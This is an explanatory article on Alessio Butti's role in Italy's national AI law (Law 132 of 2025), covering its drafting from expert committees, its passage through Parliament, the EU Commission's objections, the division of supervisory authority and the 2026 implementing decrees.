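# Alessio Butti and Italy's national AI law

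## Butti's office and the preparation of the bill, 2022 to April 2024

Alessio Butti is an Italian senator from Brothers of Italy, the right-wing party of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni. Since October 2022 he has been the undersecretary for technological innovation in Meloni's office. He was among the main government figures behind Law 132 of 23 September 2025, which the government presented as the first national AI law in the European Union. The law sets principles for the use of AI in health care, employment, the courts and public administration, makes it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), and designates two government agencies as national AI authorities. It is also an early example of a member state adding its own AI legislation to the EU's AI Act, which applies directly in every member state.

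Butti (born 1964) first entered the Chamber of Deputies in 1992 and has been a deputy or senator for most of the time since. He belonged to several successive parties of the Italian right before joining Brothers of Italy in 2012, the year it was founded. He returned to the Senate at the 2022 election, which brought Meloni to power.

### What an undersecretary can do

An undersecretary is a junior member of the government who assists a minister, or in Butti's case the Prime Minister, and carries out delegated tasks. Undersecretaries may speak for the government and answer questions in Parliament. Only one undersecretary attends the Council of Ministers, the Italian cabinet, and serves as its secretary. Butti did not hold that post, so he had no vote when the cabinet approved the AI bill.

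The cabinet appointed 39 undersecretaries on 31 October 2022. According to *Nomina del Sottosegretari di Stato* (2022), a notice from the builders' association ANCE, several went to the Prime Minister's office, including Butti, for technological innovation, and Alberto Barachini, for information and publishing. Barachini also had a part in the AI bill.

Butti received his powers on 25 November 2022, when Meloni delegated to him the Prime Minister's functions in technological innovation, the digital agenda and the country's digital transformation, expressly including AI. A later decree from the Prime Minister's office (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026) restates these terms and adds that he could set up study commissions and working groups in his field. He had considerably more authority than his junior rank suggests. In March 2023, for example, he signed the decree appointing Mario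 Nobile head of the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), which the bill would later make one of the two AI authorities.

The previous government had a minister for this field, but Butti was not one. In November 2022, a decree-law, *D.L. 11.11.2022 n.173* (2022), replaced "delegated Minister" with "delegated Authority" in the rules on the interministerial committee for the digital transition, so that someone below ministerial rank could fill the position. In a briefing, the opposition Democratic Party's deputies (Deputati PD) objected to the loss of a ministry for innovation.

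AI was not prominent in Butti's job at first. When he set out his programme to the Senate in December 2022, he listed six areas: connectivity, digital public services, digital skills, the European digital agenda, digital innovation and investment in innovative firms. The text of the hearing, Butti's *Audizione del Sottosegretario Alessio Butti sulle linee programmatiche*, is mostly about fibre, 5G and the deadlines of the EU-funded recovery plan. By the end of May 2023 he had announced a first 150 million euros for AI start-ups, as Mapelli reported in *L'Italia sull'AI coi primi 150 mln* (2023).

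### The AI Act and the Italian route to a law

The AI Act takes a risk-based approach, placing heavier duties on those who build and use systems that could do more harm to people's safety or fundamental rights. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour. High-risk systems must meet technical and documentation requirements and carry the CE mark before they go on sale. Many ordinary applications face light duties or none.

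Member states do not have to copy these rules into national law, but they must choose the national authorities that will enforce them. The authorities' functions include supervising the market and overseeing the outside bodies that certify high-risk systems. The Act leaves national security, defence and most criminal law to the member states.

In Italy the government can propose a law by approving a bill in the Council of Ministers and sending it to either chamber of Parliament. The Senate and the Chamber of Deputies must then pass identical text, so if the second chamber changes anything, the bill goes back to the first. Parliament can also delegate the details to the government. It sets the subject, the time limit and the guiding principles, and the government then writes legislative decrees, which have the force of law.

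The AI bill contained two such delegations, one to adapt Italian law to the AI Act and one to deal with unlawful uses of AI. The second was more delicate because, in criminal matters, the Constitutional Court requires Parliament to fix the kind of penalty and its maximum in advance. The Senate's justice committee noted this requirement in an opinion printed in the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

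### The Greco committee

On 6 July 2023 the interministerial committee for the digital transition decided to revise the national AI programme for 2022-2024, inherited from the previous government. For the revision, Butti used a committee of experts, which a decree of 13 October 2023 created to support him directly. He presented the expert committee to the press on 9 November.

Its coordinator was Gianluigi Greco, professor of computer science at the University of Calabria and president of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence. AgID's press release *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023) names thirteen members. Most were academics in computing, engineering or management. The members included Maria Chiara Carrozza, president of the National Research Council; Paolo Benanti, an adviser on AI to Pope Francis; and one professor of constitutional law, Edoardo Raffiotta.

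The committee's formal task was to update the strategy, and it had no mandate to draft a bill. A technical secretariat of nineteen people at AgID, fifteen of them chosen by Butti and his department, prepared its papers. AgID's *Determinazione direttoriale*, which established the secretariat, required the final document to be delivered to Butti by 31 January 2024. The secretariat's members received no extra pay. They also had to sign a confidentiality undertaking, which makes it hard for outsiders to trace how any one idea from the committee became a clause in the bill.

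The trilogue on the AI Act, the negotiation in which the European Parliament, the member states' governments and the European Commission settle the final text of an EU law, began on 14 June 2023, the day the Parliament adopted its negotiating position. Italy decided to revise its strategy three weeks later and appointed the committee four months after the talks began. Butti introduced the committee's members to the press a month before the negotiators reached a deal. In October 2025, however, he told an interviewer, Astorri, in *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale*, that Italy had started before the AI Act reached the trilogue stage, and cited the appointment of the committee.

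Butti's statement is wrong on the evidence he offered. The start-up fund of May 2023 came two weeks before the talks, but funding companies does not count as starting work on a law. Earlier governments had produced AI plans from 2018 onward, but Butti can hardly have meant those. He could accurately have said that his committee was working before the AI Act was final.

### From the committees to the cabinet

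A second committee, which Barachini had set up to study the effects of AI on publishing and information, was working in the same building. Benanti, already a member of Butti's committee, became chair of Barachini's. Creatori di Futuro's *La fabbrica (AI) di San Pietro*, which draws on an interview with Benanti, gives the fullest account of how the two committees contributed to the bill.

Barachini's committee contributed ideas on copyright and labelling. One was the opt-out, which lets developers extract data from works to train AI unless the rights holder has forbidden it. Another was watermarking, which marks machine-made content so that people can recognise it. Both subjects became part of the bill's fourth chapter, which Butti's and Barachini's departments negotiated over inside the Prime Minister's office. They mainly discussed copyright.

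The government announced the bill in early March 2024 and hoped to approve it before Easter, but approval took until late April, after weeks of work among several ministries. Butti was also busy with Italy's G7 presidency that spring. In March he chaired sessions in Trento where ministers adopted a declaration on AI in the public sector, as reported in Espansione TV's *G7, la dichiarazione dei ministri che promuove lo sviluppo e l'utilizzo etico* (2024).

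Meloni prompted at least one large late addition to the bill. The first drafts had no money for investment, and the drafters added up to one billion euros after she announced it at a government event on 12 March.

The offices may not have worked together smoothly. Razzante (2024), in *La guerra nel centrodestra per il controllo dei media*, described Butti and Adolfo Urso, the minister for enterprise, as rivals for powers over digital policy, and Barachini as guarding the media for his party, Forza Italia. The article is an opinion column written seven months after the event, and it gives no example from the drafting.

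The Council of Ministers approved the bill, then 26 articles long, on 23 April 2024. Its provisions covered a national strategy, national authorities, measures to promote AI, copyright and criminal penalties. Butti helped present it at the press conference. According to Il Sussidiario, he said Italy's government was the first to have legislated on AI after the approval of the AI Act. The claim was premature, because the cabinet had only approved a proposal, which Parliament did not pass until September 2025, and the AI Act still needed the final vote of the member states' governments, which came on 21 May 2024. Butti also said the government had chosen an ordinary bill because Meloni wanted a real debate in Parliament.

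The bill reached the Senate on 20 May 2024. Its title page lists the Prime Minister, Giorgia Meloni, and the Minister of Justice, Carlo Nordio, as its proposers. Nordio's signature fits the bill's contents, which included a new offence, heavier sentences for crimes committed with AI, and limits on judges' use of AI. Butti is not named, but undersecretaries do not ordinarily sign government bills, so his absence is weak evidence about who prepared it.

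### What the committee proposed and what reached the bill

In September 2025 Butti told Paolo Alfieri, in *Lavoro, ricerca e diritti fondamentali*, that the bill had taken in "a substantial part" of the committee's work, and he said much the same to Astorri three weeks later. The committee's strategy for 2024-2026 is public and can be compared with the bill. An executive summary came out shortly before the bill, as Lusardi and Faranda noted in *Italy's AI Strategy for 2024-2026*, but the full document appeared only on 22 July 2024, three months after the cabinet approved the bill. The Prime Minister's office says that the strategy was updated after the approval of the AI Act. However, the chapter on regulators still treats the Act as yet to come and cites article numbers from an earlier draft of it. The published version is therefore probably close to the text the bill's drafters had, at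 least on that subject.

AgID's *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026* starts from a gap between AI research and business in Italy. The country ranked seventh in the world for AI publications in 2022, but only 15% of its small and medium-sized firms had begun an AI pilot project. It had 0.68 AI start-ups per million inhabitants, against about two each in France and Germany. The committee proposed action in research, public administration, business and training. To coordinate this work, it wanted a new foundation under the direct control of the Prime Minister's office, with its own fund and a national register of reusable datasets and AI models.

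The table compares its main proposals with the bill of April 2024, as Business24 summarised it from the cabinet's press release.

| The committee's proposal | The bill of April 2024 |
|---|---|
| Incentives to bring AI researchers back to Italy | Tax relief for returning workers now covers people who did AI research abroad |
| Public finance for AI firms, including venture capital | Up to €1 billion of investment in AI, cybersecurity, quantum computing and telecoms firms |
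| Help for small firms to use sandboxes (supervised spaces for testing AI systems) | AgID and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) set up and run sandboxes together |
| AI education in schools and universities, and retraining at work | A delegation to the government on AI literacy and on training by professional bodies |
| A foundation to carry out and monitor the strategy | No foundation; the strategy itself gets a legal basis, with yearly reports to Parliament |
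| A national register of datasets and models | No register |
| A new supervisory agency, independent of ACN | AgID and ACN share the role |
| No extra layer of national rules on top of the AI Act | New rules for several sectors, new criminal provisions and labelling duties |

The first four rows support Butti to different degrees. The tax relief is the closest match. The sandboxes are weak evidence, because the AI Act obliges every member state to have at least one. The committee wanted this kind of funding, but it entered the bill through Meloni's announcement, and any government wanting to promote AI might have thought of it.

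The last four rows concern institutions and the amount of regulation, where the government mostly departed from the committee's advice. The committee had listed "national over-regulation" among the risks to its strategy and recommended guidelines to help firms apply the AI Act. It is debatable whether the bill ignored that warning. The government said the bill did not overlap with the Act and covered only matters left to national law. The bill departed more clearly from the committee's advice on supervision. The committee wrote that the new agency and ACN had to be separate and independent of each other, since they would apply different bodies of law and need different expertise, but the bill made ACN itself an AI authority. Butti later described the use of two existing agencies within the Prime Minister's office as "a political choice" and contrasted it with Spain's decision to create a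 dedicated one.

Butti was still considering a foundation after the bill. At an event in 2024, he said that Italy also needed private investment and that the best instrument was "probably a foundation", as Marco Alfieri reported in *Butti* (2024).

Other documents partly support Butti's claim. When the full strategy came out, AgID (2024) described it as written to help the government define national legislation as well as strategy, which goes further than the committee's original task. Creatori di Futuro likewise treats the work of the two committees as the basis of the bill. Benanti, the only member of both, described their role more modestly. He called a committee's work "pre-political" because the experts analysed the situation and offered options, but the decisions belonged to the politicians.

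The comparison supports Benanti's description more than Butti's. The committee supplied themes and several of the measures to promote AI. The copyright provisions came more from Barachini's committee, and nothing in the strategy resembles the new offence or the heavier sentences. Butti played a larger part than his committee did. He created the committee and received its work, his department took part in the drafting, and he defended the bill in public, including the choice of authorities, which his experts had advised against.

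## The bill in Parliament, May 2024 to September 2025

The Senate passed the bill on 20 March 2025. The Chamber of Deputies passed an amended version on 25 June, by 136 votes to 94 with 5 abstentions. Because of the amendments, the bill returned to the Senate, which accepted the Chamber's text on 17 September by 77 votes to 55, with 2 abstentions. Before that final vote, the governing parties said they would vote for the bill, and the Democratic Party, the Five Star Movement, Italia Viva and the Greens and Left Alliance said they would vote against it.

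Despite its long passage through Parliament, the bill grew only from 26 articles to 28, and Agrati (2025), in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, found that it still did not differ much from the government's proposal. The Senate's most important addition was a third delegation of legislative power to the government, covering the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI, and its largest deletion followed a warning from Brussels.

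### The Commission's detailed opinion

A 2015 EU directive requires member states to notify the European Commission of planned technical rules, including rules for online services, and to wait at least three months before adopting them. Italy notified the Commission of parts of the AI bill on 2 August 2024. The Commission responded on 4 November with detailed opinion C(2024) 7814, a formal warning that the draft may conflict with EU law. A state that ignores such a warning risks infringement proceedings, which can end in the EU's Court of Justice.

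The opinion concerned two provisions, one on labelling AI-made content and one on data centres. Agrati analysed it, and so did Burelli (2025), another scholar of EU law at the University of Milan, in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*. Both worked from an annex to the Chamber's proceedings, so they partly reconstructed the legal grounds they give.

Article 23 of the original bill would have required broadcasters and streaming services to mark AI-generated or AI-altered content with the letters "IA" at the beginning and end. Video platforms would have had to let users declare uploads made with AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act already obliges developers to make artificial content detectable and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Because EU regulations apply directly, a member state may not re-enact their rules as national law, and Agrati argued that it may not tighten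 them either. The bill tightened them by prescribing the form of the label. Burelli thought the AI Act left member states more room than most regulations do, but she still considered deleting the article urgent. The Senate removed the whole article, including the labelling duties that originated in Barachini's committee.

The Senate also rewrote several provisions that were not covered by the opinion but went further than the AI Act. It replaced the bill's definition of an AI model with the Act's. It dropped a duty to explain an AI tool's benefits and the logic of its decisions to patients, but kept their right to know that doctors are using one. The original bill had allowed AI in the courts only for organising work and legal research. The new text instead reserves every decision on the law, the facts and the evidence for the judge.

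Agrati concluded that these changes had brought the bill broadly into line with EU law, although she still saw a risk of infringement proceedings. Both scholars doubted that Italy needed the law, and Burelli thought its purpose was mainly political. Butti described relations with Brussels more favourably. According to the Camera dei deputati's *Bollettino delle Giunte e delle Commissioni parlamentari* (2025), he told deputies on 27 May 2025 that the government had discussed and shared the bill with the Commission and with the European Parliament's rapporteurs on the AI Act. The Commission had replied with a formal warning, which he did not mention.

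### Data and servers in Italy

The Commission also objected to a procurement preference in Article 5 of the bill, on economic development. The article directed public bodies' purchasing platforms to favour AI suppliers that kept and processed "critical" data in data centres in Italy. On the two scholars' reading, the word "critical" was too vague, and favouring Italian data centres conflicted with free movement in the single market.

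The Senate changed "critical" to "strategic" and wrote that public bodies "may" favour such suppliers. Agrati thought this insufficient because even an optional preference encourages public bodies to treat suppliers in other member states less well. Burelli had pointed to amendments with a simpler fix, which would have extended the preference to data centres anywhere in the EU, but the Senate's text still referred only to Italy. The Senate also tightened the preference by requiring suppliers to keep their backup and recovery arrangements in Italy too.

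The text that the Senate passed in March 2025, the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), also contained a much stricter rule. Article 6, on national security, required AI systems for public-sector use to run on servers in Italy, whatever data they handled, except for systems used abroad in military operations. The stated aim was the sovereignty and security of citizens' sensitive data.

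At the third reading, Lorenzo Basso, a Democratic Party senator, recalled the dispute over this rule (Senato della Repubblica, *342a seduta pubblica, Resoconto stenografico*, 2025). He said that the Senate had argued for hours over his proposal to limit the duty to strategic and sensitive data, and that the majority had refused. He then read out remarks by Lucio Malan, leader of the Brothers of Italy senators, who had defended the wider duty as a clear choice and said that senators were free to vote as they thought right. Basso opposed the majority and may have been biased, but Malan's insistence on that freedom suggests that the senators had gone further than the government wanted.

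The government then undid the server rule through an amendment to Article 6, which it had tabled in the Chamber by 27 May. On 12 June the Chamber's committees approved it together with identical amendments from Anna Ascani of the Democratic Party and Giulia Pastorella of the centrist party Azione. Butti endorsed the amendments that day without giving a reason. The Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) prints the Senate's text beside the Chamber's. The only difference in Article 6 is the deletion of the server rule, so these amendments must have removed it.

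At the third reading, Basso proposed a motion asking the government to consider restoring the duty for strategic and sensitive data. Butti and the rapporteur opposed it, and the Senate rejected it. Basso complained that the majority had gone from protecting all data to protecting none. His own party's deputies had also proposed deleting the duty, which weakens his complaint, though he had wanted a narrower rule from the start. Tino Magni, of the Greens and Left Alliance, mocked a coalition of "sovereignists" for giving up control of the country's data. Licia Ronzulli of Forza Italia said that Parliament had strengthened personal data protection and national security, but nobody from the majority explained why the server rule had changed.

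The law kept only the optional preference. A public body may favour an AI supplier that keeps strategic data and its backup arrangements in Italian data centres, as long as it respects competition law, non-discrimination and proportionality. The law does not require public-sector AI systems to run in Italy.

### What Butti defended and conceded

Two Chamber committees, one for transport and telecommunications and one for industry, began examining the bill together on 16 April 2025, with Butti speaking for the government. Deputies tabled 383 amendments. The two rapporteurs recommended rejecting most of them, and Butti agreed. The chair ruled out some others, including one to create a foundation, which Greco's committee had also wanted, because the amendment did not set out the cost. The Chamber instead added to the bill a government committee to coordinate policy towards the bodies and foundations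 already working on AI.

At the first sitting, Butti said Parliament should take the time it needed, but warned that a slow passage could make the bill obsolete. Ascani thought it was already obsolete, because the government had designed it to anticipate parts of the AI Act that were now in force. Butti also said that Italy was the only EU country preparing a comprehensive AI law. Spain's cabinet had approved a draft AI law a month earlier, but that draft dealt mainly with enforcing the AI Act, so his statement holds if "comprehensive" means covering many sectors.

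On 27 May the opposition deputy Luca Pastorino asked to add respect for data protection law to the bill's stated aims. Butti replied that the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, applied whether or not the bill cited it. He was right about the law, and the committees rejected the amendment. On 12 June the rapporteurs proposed wording on children's consent that did not mention the GDPR, and Pastorella asked why. Butti repeated his argument but agreed to postpone the vote. The text the Chamber passed requires a parent's consent before anyone processes the data of a child under fourteen in connection with AI, and it cites the GDPR.

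Enrico Cappelletti of the Five Star Movement wanted the bill to define "AI bias", the tendency of a system to reproduce prejudices in the data it has learned from. Another deputy gave the example of software that compares job applicants' CVs. On 28 May, Butti refused because the AI Act contains no such definition and, he said, scientists had found it practically impossible to agree on one. He accepted, however, that the law had to deal with the problem at its source, the quality of the data, since bad data could produce unfair or harmful results for particular groups.

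This was agreement in principle and did not change the text. The bill already required the data and processes used to develop AI to be correct, reliable and of good quality, and the Chamber left that clause as it was. Pastorella answered Butti's argument about the AI Act by pointing out that the Act does deal with bias without defining it, for instance by letting developers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to reduce discriminatory results. The committees rejected the definition.

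Butti also opposed a Five Star amendment that would have required AI systems in health care to refer users to public health services if the systems detected signs of physical or psychological fragility. He asked who would train the algorithms, on what data, and who would take responsibility for intervening. He added that the health ministry was also against the amendment. Cappelletti argued that people needed a human service to turn to because these systems might give wrong advice.

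The opposition won some changes. According to the Camera dei deputati, Butti supported a Democratic Party amendment on small firms and another on the new delegation of legislative powers over training data. He also backed Pastorella's amendment to the article on health research, evidently the one that removed the need for ethics committees to approve the use of health data to develop AI. Researchers must still notify the Garante, which has thirty days to block a project. Orfeo Mazzella, a Five Star senator, later objected that this left the protection of the public to the organisations holding the data.

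A clause on political interference also began with the opposition. Francesca Ghirra, of the Greens and Left Alliance, wanted to protect public debate from interference by foreign states and private companies. With Butti's agreement, the rapporteurs offered a reworded version, which she refused as too weak. The final text protects democratic debate from unlawful interference "by anyone". Mazzella asked in the Senate who would decide what counted as unlawful. The bill does not specify this.

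### AgID, ACN and the Garante

The bill named AgID and ACN as the national AI authorities throughout its passage. The Garante had asked for the role in March 2024, before the cabinet approved the bill. Its president, Pasquale Stanzione, wrote to Parliament and the government that AI's effect on people's rights required a strictly independent authority. He argued that the Garante met this condition and already had experience with automated decisions.

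Ascani argued against the two agencies on 16 April 2025, saying that the AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and that AgID and ACN are subject to the government's influence. She said governments may use high-risk AI themselves, so a government agency could end up supervising its own superiors. Marco Lombardo of Azione later made the same objection in the Senate, adding that the government appoints the agencies' heads. Butti had signed the appointment of the head of AgID.

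The majority gave several answers. Salvatore Deidda, of Brothers of Italy, said that people with clear party backgrounds often sit on the so-called independent authorities too. That may be true, but members' past politics matter less than whether the government can give the authority instructions. Andrea Caroppo of Forza Italia, one of the rapporteurs, said that the AI Act leaves the choice to member states, and that the government wanted to avoid multiplying authorities and scattering their powers. Butti agreed that the authorities had to act independently, but said that no EU country had so far created an independent authority specially for AI. He later called the arrangement "a political choice", which was franker because it no longer suggested that Italy was only following other countries.

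Butti's comparison with Spain's dedicated agency only partly supports his case. Italy could rely on agencies that already had staff and expertise. But the Spanish agency, created in 2023, belongs to the ministry for digital transformation, so it is not independent of the government either. Butti's statement of April 2025 is therefore accurate, and Spain is not a model for Ascani's proposal, though this does not answer her objection. Spain's draft law of March 2025 also put its data protection authority in charge of supervising some sensitive uses, such as biometric systems and border control.

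For high-risk systems in policing, border control, justice and democratic processes, the AI Act requires supervision by the data protection authority or by a body that meets the same conditions of independence. The Garante therefore had its strongest case against ACN in these fields. In June the Chamber's committees rejected every amendment to the article on the authorities that came to a vote. The Senate rapporteur, Gianni Rosa, later listed among the Chamber's changes a clause preserving the powers of the Garante and the communications regulator. The clause did not in itself give the Garante any new powers over AI.

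There was some confusion about this even within the majority. At the third reading, Ronzulli wrongly told senators that the bill set up an independent supervisory body.

### Workers' protection and the last sitting

The bill's article on employment requires employers to tell workers when they use AI and forbids discrimination in AI-based management, which the opposition thought was too little. On 12 June 2025 the committees rejected all 35 amendments to the article that came to a vote, with Butti again supporting the rapporteurs. One amendment, backed by Vinicio Peluffo of the Democratic Party, would have stated that the employer remains responsible for managing staff even when the process involves AI. The Camera dei deputati bulletin contains no reply to him from Butti or the rapporteurs.

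Peluffo also wanted seats for trade unions and employers' associations on the new observatory on AI at work. The committees voted this down too, although the industry committee had unanimously recommended involving both sides after its own inquiry into AI. The bill leaves the observatory's membership to a decree of the labour minister, so the unions could still be included but are not guaranteed a place.

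In the Senate, Susanna Camusso, a former leader of Italy's largest trade union, argued that spending on AI would achieve little without basic digital training for older workers. According to figures she cited from CNEL, the national council for the economy and labour, only 4.7% of firms with more than ten employees invested in AI. Luigi Nave of the Five Star Movement objected that the bill did not forbid dismissals decided by an algorithm and set aside no money for retraining.

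Ronzulli, speaking for the majority shortly before Nave, had told senators that the bill provided for continuous training, labour market monitoring and safeguards against discrimination. Andrea De Priamo of Brothers of Italy, who spoke after Nave, said that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed in the United States, but he did not address Nave's point about dismissals. Nino Germanà of the League, which also supported the bill, came closer to the critics when he warned that the training measures had to be put into practice and needed real investment. The opposition also called the bill's one billion euros of investment far too small.

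Butti hardly spoke on 17 September. According to the Senato della Repubblica transcript, he waived the government's reply to the general debate, in which only opposition senators had taken part, and then agreed with the rapporteur on each group of amendments. De Priamo thanked him for guiding the bill with close attention to Parliament, including the opposition. Silvia Fregolent of Italia Viva acknowledged that he had always been willing to talk to her party, but said the final text did not show it.

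## Law 132, its implementing decrees and the EU AI Act

Law 132 took effect on 10 October 2025. Some of its 28 articles changed Italian law immediately, mainly those on crime, copyright, the courts and health research. Many others state principles or leave the rules to later decrees, two of which the government adopted in 2026.

### What changed in October 2025

Besides creating the deepfake offence, Law 132 allows a longer sentence for any crime if the offender used AI as an insidious means, if the AI hindered public or private defence, or if it made the consequences worse. Using AI to deceive someone in the exercise of a political right, such as voting, carries two to six years in prison, and using it to manipulate financial markets carries two to seven.

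The law now states explicitly that copyright protects works of the human mind. A work made with AI tools qualifies if it results from the author's own intellectual effort, and the courts will have to decide how much effort is enough. Developers may extract text and data from works they can lawfully access, within existing exceptions in Italian copyright law, one of which lets rights holders opt out. A developer who ignores an opt-out now commits a criminal offence.

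The GDPR forbids the use of health data unless one of several listed grounds applies, such as substantial public interest. Under Article 8 of Law 132, research to build AI for prevention, diagnosis and treatment meets this ground when public bodies, non-profit organisations or research hospitals carry it out. Companies in the health sector qualify if they join such projects. Researchers may reuse patients' records without fresh consent once they have removed names and other direct identifiers, and a general notice on a website is enough to inform patients. Such records can still be personal data, because the remaining details may identify a patient. The Garante has thirty days to block a project in advance, and it can still inspect, stop and penalise projects after that.

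Article 11 requires employers to tell workers about AI only in the cases that a 1997 decree on employment information already covers, so it added little to what they already had to disclose. Since 2023, those cases have been limited to fully automated systems that monitor staff or help decide on hiring, management and dismissal. An employer probably does not have to disclose that a manager consulted a chatbot before deciding on a promotion.

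Under Article 4, children under fourteen need a parent's consent to use AI and for the processing of their data. The consent requirement for using AI is new, whereas Italy had already set fourteen as the age of consent for data processing by online services. Older teenagers can consent to data processing themselves if the information about it is easy to find and understand. The article does not specify how a chatbot company should check a user's age or a parent's identity, and it sets no penalty of its own.

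Article 15 reserves judicial decisions to the judge but allows AI for organising the courts and simplifying judicial work, under rules set by the justice ministry. Until the AI Act is fully in operation, the ministry must authorise any use of AI in the ordinary courts, after consulting AgID and ACN. The law also moves lawsuits about how an AI system works to the ordinary tribunals, so justices of the peace can no longer hear them.

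### The complaint that the law is too generic

Critics have called the law too generic, and much of the text supports that criticism. Public authorities must "promote" AI in industry and "facilitate" access to good data. Employers are to use AI "to improve working conditions". Professionals such as lawyers and accountants may use AI only to support their own work and must tell clients, in clear language, which systems they use. The law sets no penalty for breaking either rule. Public offices must train their staff from existing budgets. The law's only new public spending is 300,000 euros a year for two years, for AI experiments at the foreign ministry.

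The law also left many rules to be set later. The labour minister had 90 days to decide who sits on the observatory on AI at work, and the health minister had 120 days to simplify the use of data in medical research. The intelligence services and ACN were to have their own regulations. Parliament gave the government twelve months to use the three delegations, which covered the AI Act, unlawful uses of AI and training data.

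Some of this work went to Butti's office. His department drafts the national AI strategy, and the department's head sits with the directors of AgID and ACN on the committee that coordinates the two agencies. The health minister can issue decrees on AI in electronic health records only with the agreement of whoever holds Butti's delegation and of the government's authority for security. Butti also sits on the government committee that steers publicly funded AI bodies.

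Butti had answered one version of the complaint in the Chamber, when he refused to define "AI bias". The lack of scientific agreement is a fair reason to leave a technical term undefined, and a national definition could later have clashed with the Act. It is a weaker reason for leaving some duties without penalties, since Parliament could have added them without settling any scientific question. A framework law can reasonably leave details to decrees, but its value then depends heavily on whether the government writes them.

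### Does the law complement the AI Act?

Butti argued for a national law on the grounds that the AI Act covers only part of the subject. In his view, the Italian law complements the Act with rules for particular sectors, criminal law, and defence and security.

Criminal law is his strongest example. The AI Act provides for fines and orders against companies and other organisations but leaves crimes and prison sentences to the member states. A separate 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to make sharing sexually explicit deepfakes without consent a crime punishable by prison. Law 132 goes further by also covering deepfakes without sexual content, although older Italian offences such as defamation could already cover some of these cases.

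Law 132's article on health research provides a legal ground for using patients' data, which the AI Act does not. The article on judges also goes further than the Act, which treats AI that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk but contains no general rule reserving decisions to judges. The employment article mostly refers back to existing Italian law.

His argument is weakest on defence and security. The AI Act excludes military and national security uses, which does leave a gap. But Article 6 of the Italian law also excludes this kind of activity when the armed forces, the intelligence services, ACN or, in some cases, the police carry it out. These bodies must still respect constitutional rights and avoid interfering with democratic debate, and AI development must meet the law's general standards for data quality. The law leaves the detailed rules for the intelligence services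 and ACN to regulations, so it fills little of the gap itself.

Article 3 also says that the law creates no new obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. Yet lawyers must now tell clients about the AI they use, and a twelve-year-old needs a parent's permission to use a chatbot. These rules are consistent with Article 3 if it covers only requirements for the technology and its suppliers, and not the conduct of users. That reading fits the lawyers' duty better than the parental permission rule, because the company offering the chatbot would in practice have to build the age check.

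Article 1 requires courts to interpret Law 132 in line with the AI Act if the two conflict, and EU law prevails over Italian law in any case. Companies might still have to go to court to find out which duties apply to them. This uncertainty is one reason to take seriously the doubts of Agrati and Burelli, who questioned the need for the law after the Commission's detailed opinion.

### An example: a harmful deepfake

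Suppose a man uses an AI tool to make a video in which a colleague appears to insult customers. He posts it without her consent, her employer believes it, and she loses her job.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires the company that supplies the tool to ensure that software can detect the video as artificial. Anyone who uses AI to produce a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional. If the man posted the video out of private spite, he probably had no duty under the Act to label it. A communications agency that posted it for a client would have had that duty, and could face a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). The EU has also produced a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling such content. The final version dates from 10 June 2026, according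 to Fabiani, Zampone and colleagues (2026) in *Osservatorio*.

The prison sentence comes from Law 132. A prosecutor would have to show that the man spread images, video or a voice falsified with AI, that the colleague had not consented, that the content could deceive people into thinking it was genuine, and that it caused her unjust harm. The example meets all four conditions, so he risks one to five years in prison. She would normally have to file a complaint first. Prosecutors can act without one if the victim is incapable because of age or illness, if the victim is a public authority attacked because of its functions, or if the deepfake is connected with another crime that they must prosecute even without a complaint.

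A clear label could help the man's defence, because viewers would be less likely to take the video for real. But a private person can commit the Italian crime without having a duty to label anything. The man would commit it only if he passed the video on or published it. The agency would break the AI Act by leaving out the label, even if nobody suffered harm.

### From two drafts to two decrees

On 10 June 2026 the Council of Ministers gave preliminary approval to two legislative decrees, according to ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 177 del 10 giugno* (2026). The first covered the powers of the authorities and the use of AI in training, and the second covered policing and civil and criminal liability. Alfredo Mantovano, the undersecretary who serves as the cabinet's secretary, announced them. Preliminary approval only starts the consultation. On 3 July the government sent Parliament the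 draft of the first decree and asked for an urgent opinion, although the Garante and the regions had not yet given theirs, according to the covering letter in Governo italiano's *Adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni del regolamento (UE) 2024/1689* (2026). The Garante adopted its opinion on 14 July, according to Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026).

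The cabinet gave final approval to both decrees on 4 August 2026. The policing and liability decree became Legislative Decree 160 of 2026 and took effect on 30 September. The decree on authorities and training became Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026. It was published on 8 October, two days before the original deadline in Law 132, and took effect on 23 October. It has almost twice as many articles as the law it implements, with 54 according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026).

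Neither title mentions the third delegation, on training data. Decree 179 touches on the subject by extending trade secret protection to components used in training algorithms, but Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* says the decree was issued under the separate delegation on adapting Italian law to the AI Act.

### Who supervises what

Law 132 had already named AgID and ACN, and Decree 179 gives them their working powers. Market surveillance means checking AI systems that are on sale or in use and acting against those that break the rules. Under the law, the government was to let the surveillance authority demand information from suppliers, carry out unannounced inspections and check real-world tests of high-risk systems. Studio Cataldi describes the following division.

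| Authority | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| ACN | General market surveillance, and contact point for the EU |
| Bank of Italy, CONSOB (financial markets) and IVASS (insurance) | High-risk systems in banking, finance and insurance |
| Garante | Sensitive uses affecting civil rights, including biometrics, emotion recognition and justice |
| AgID | No market surveillance; it assesses and monitors the bodies that certify AI systems |

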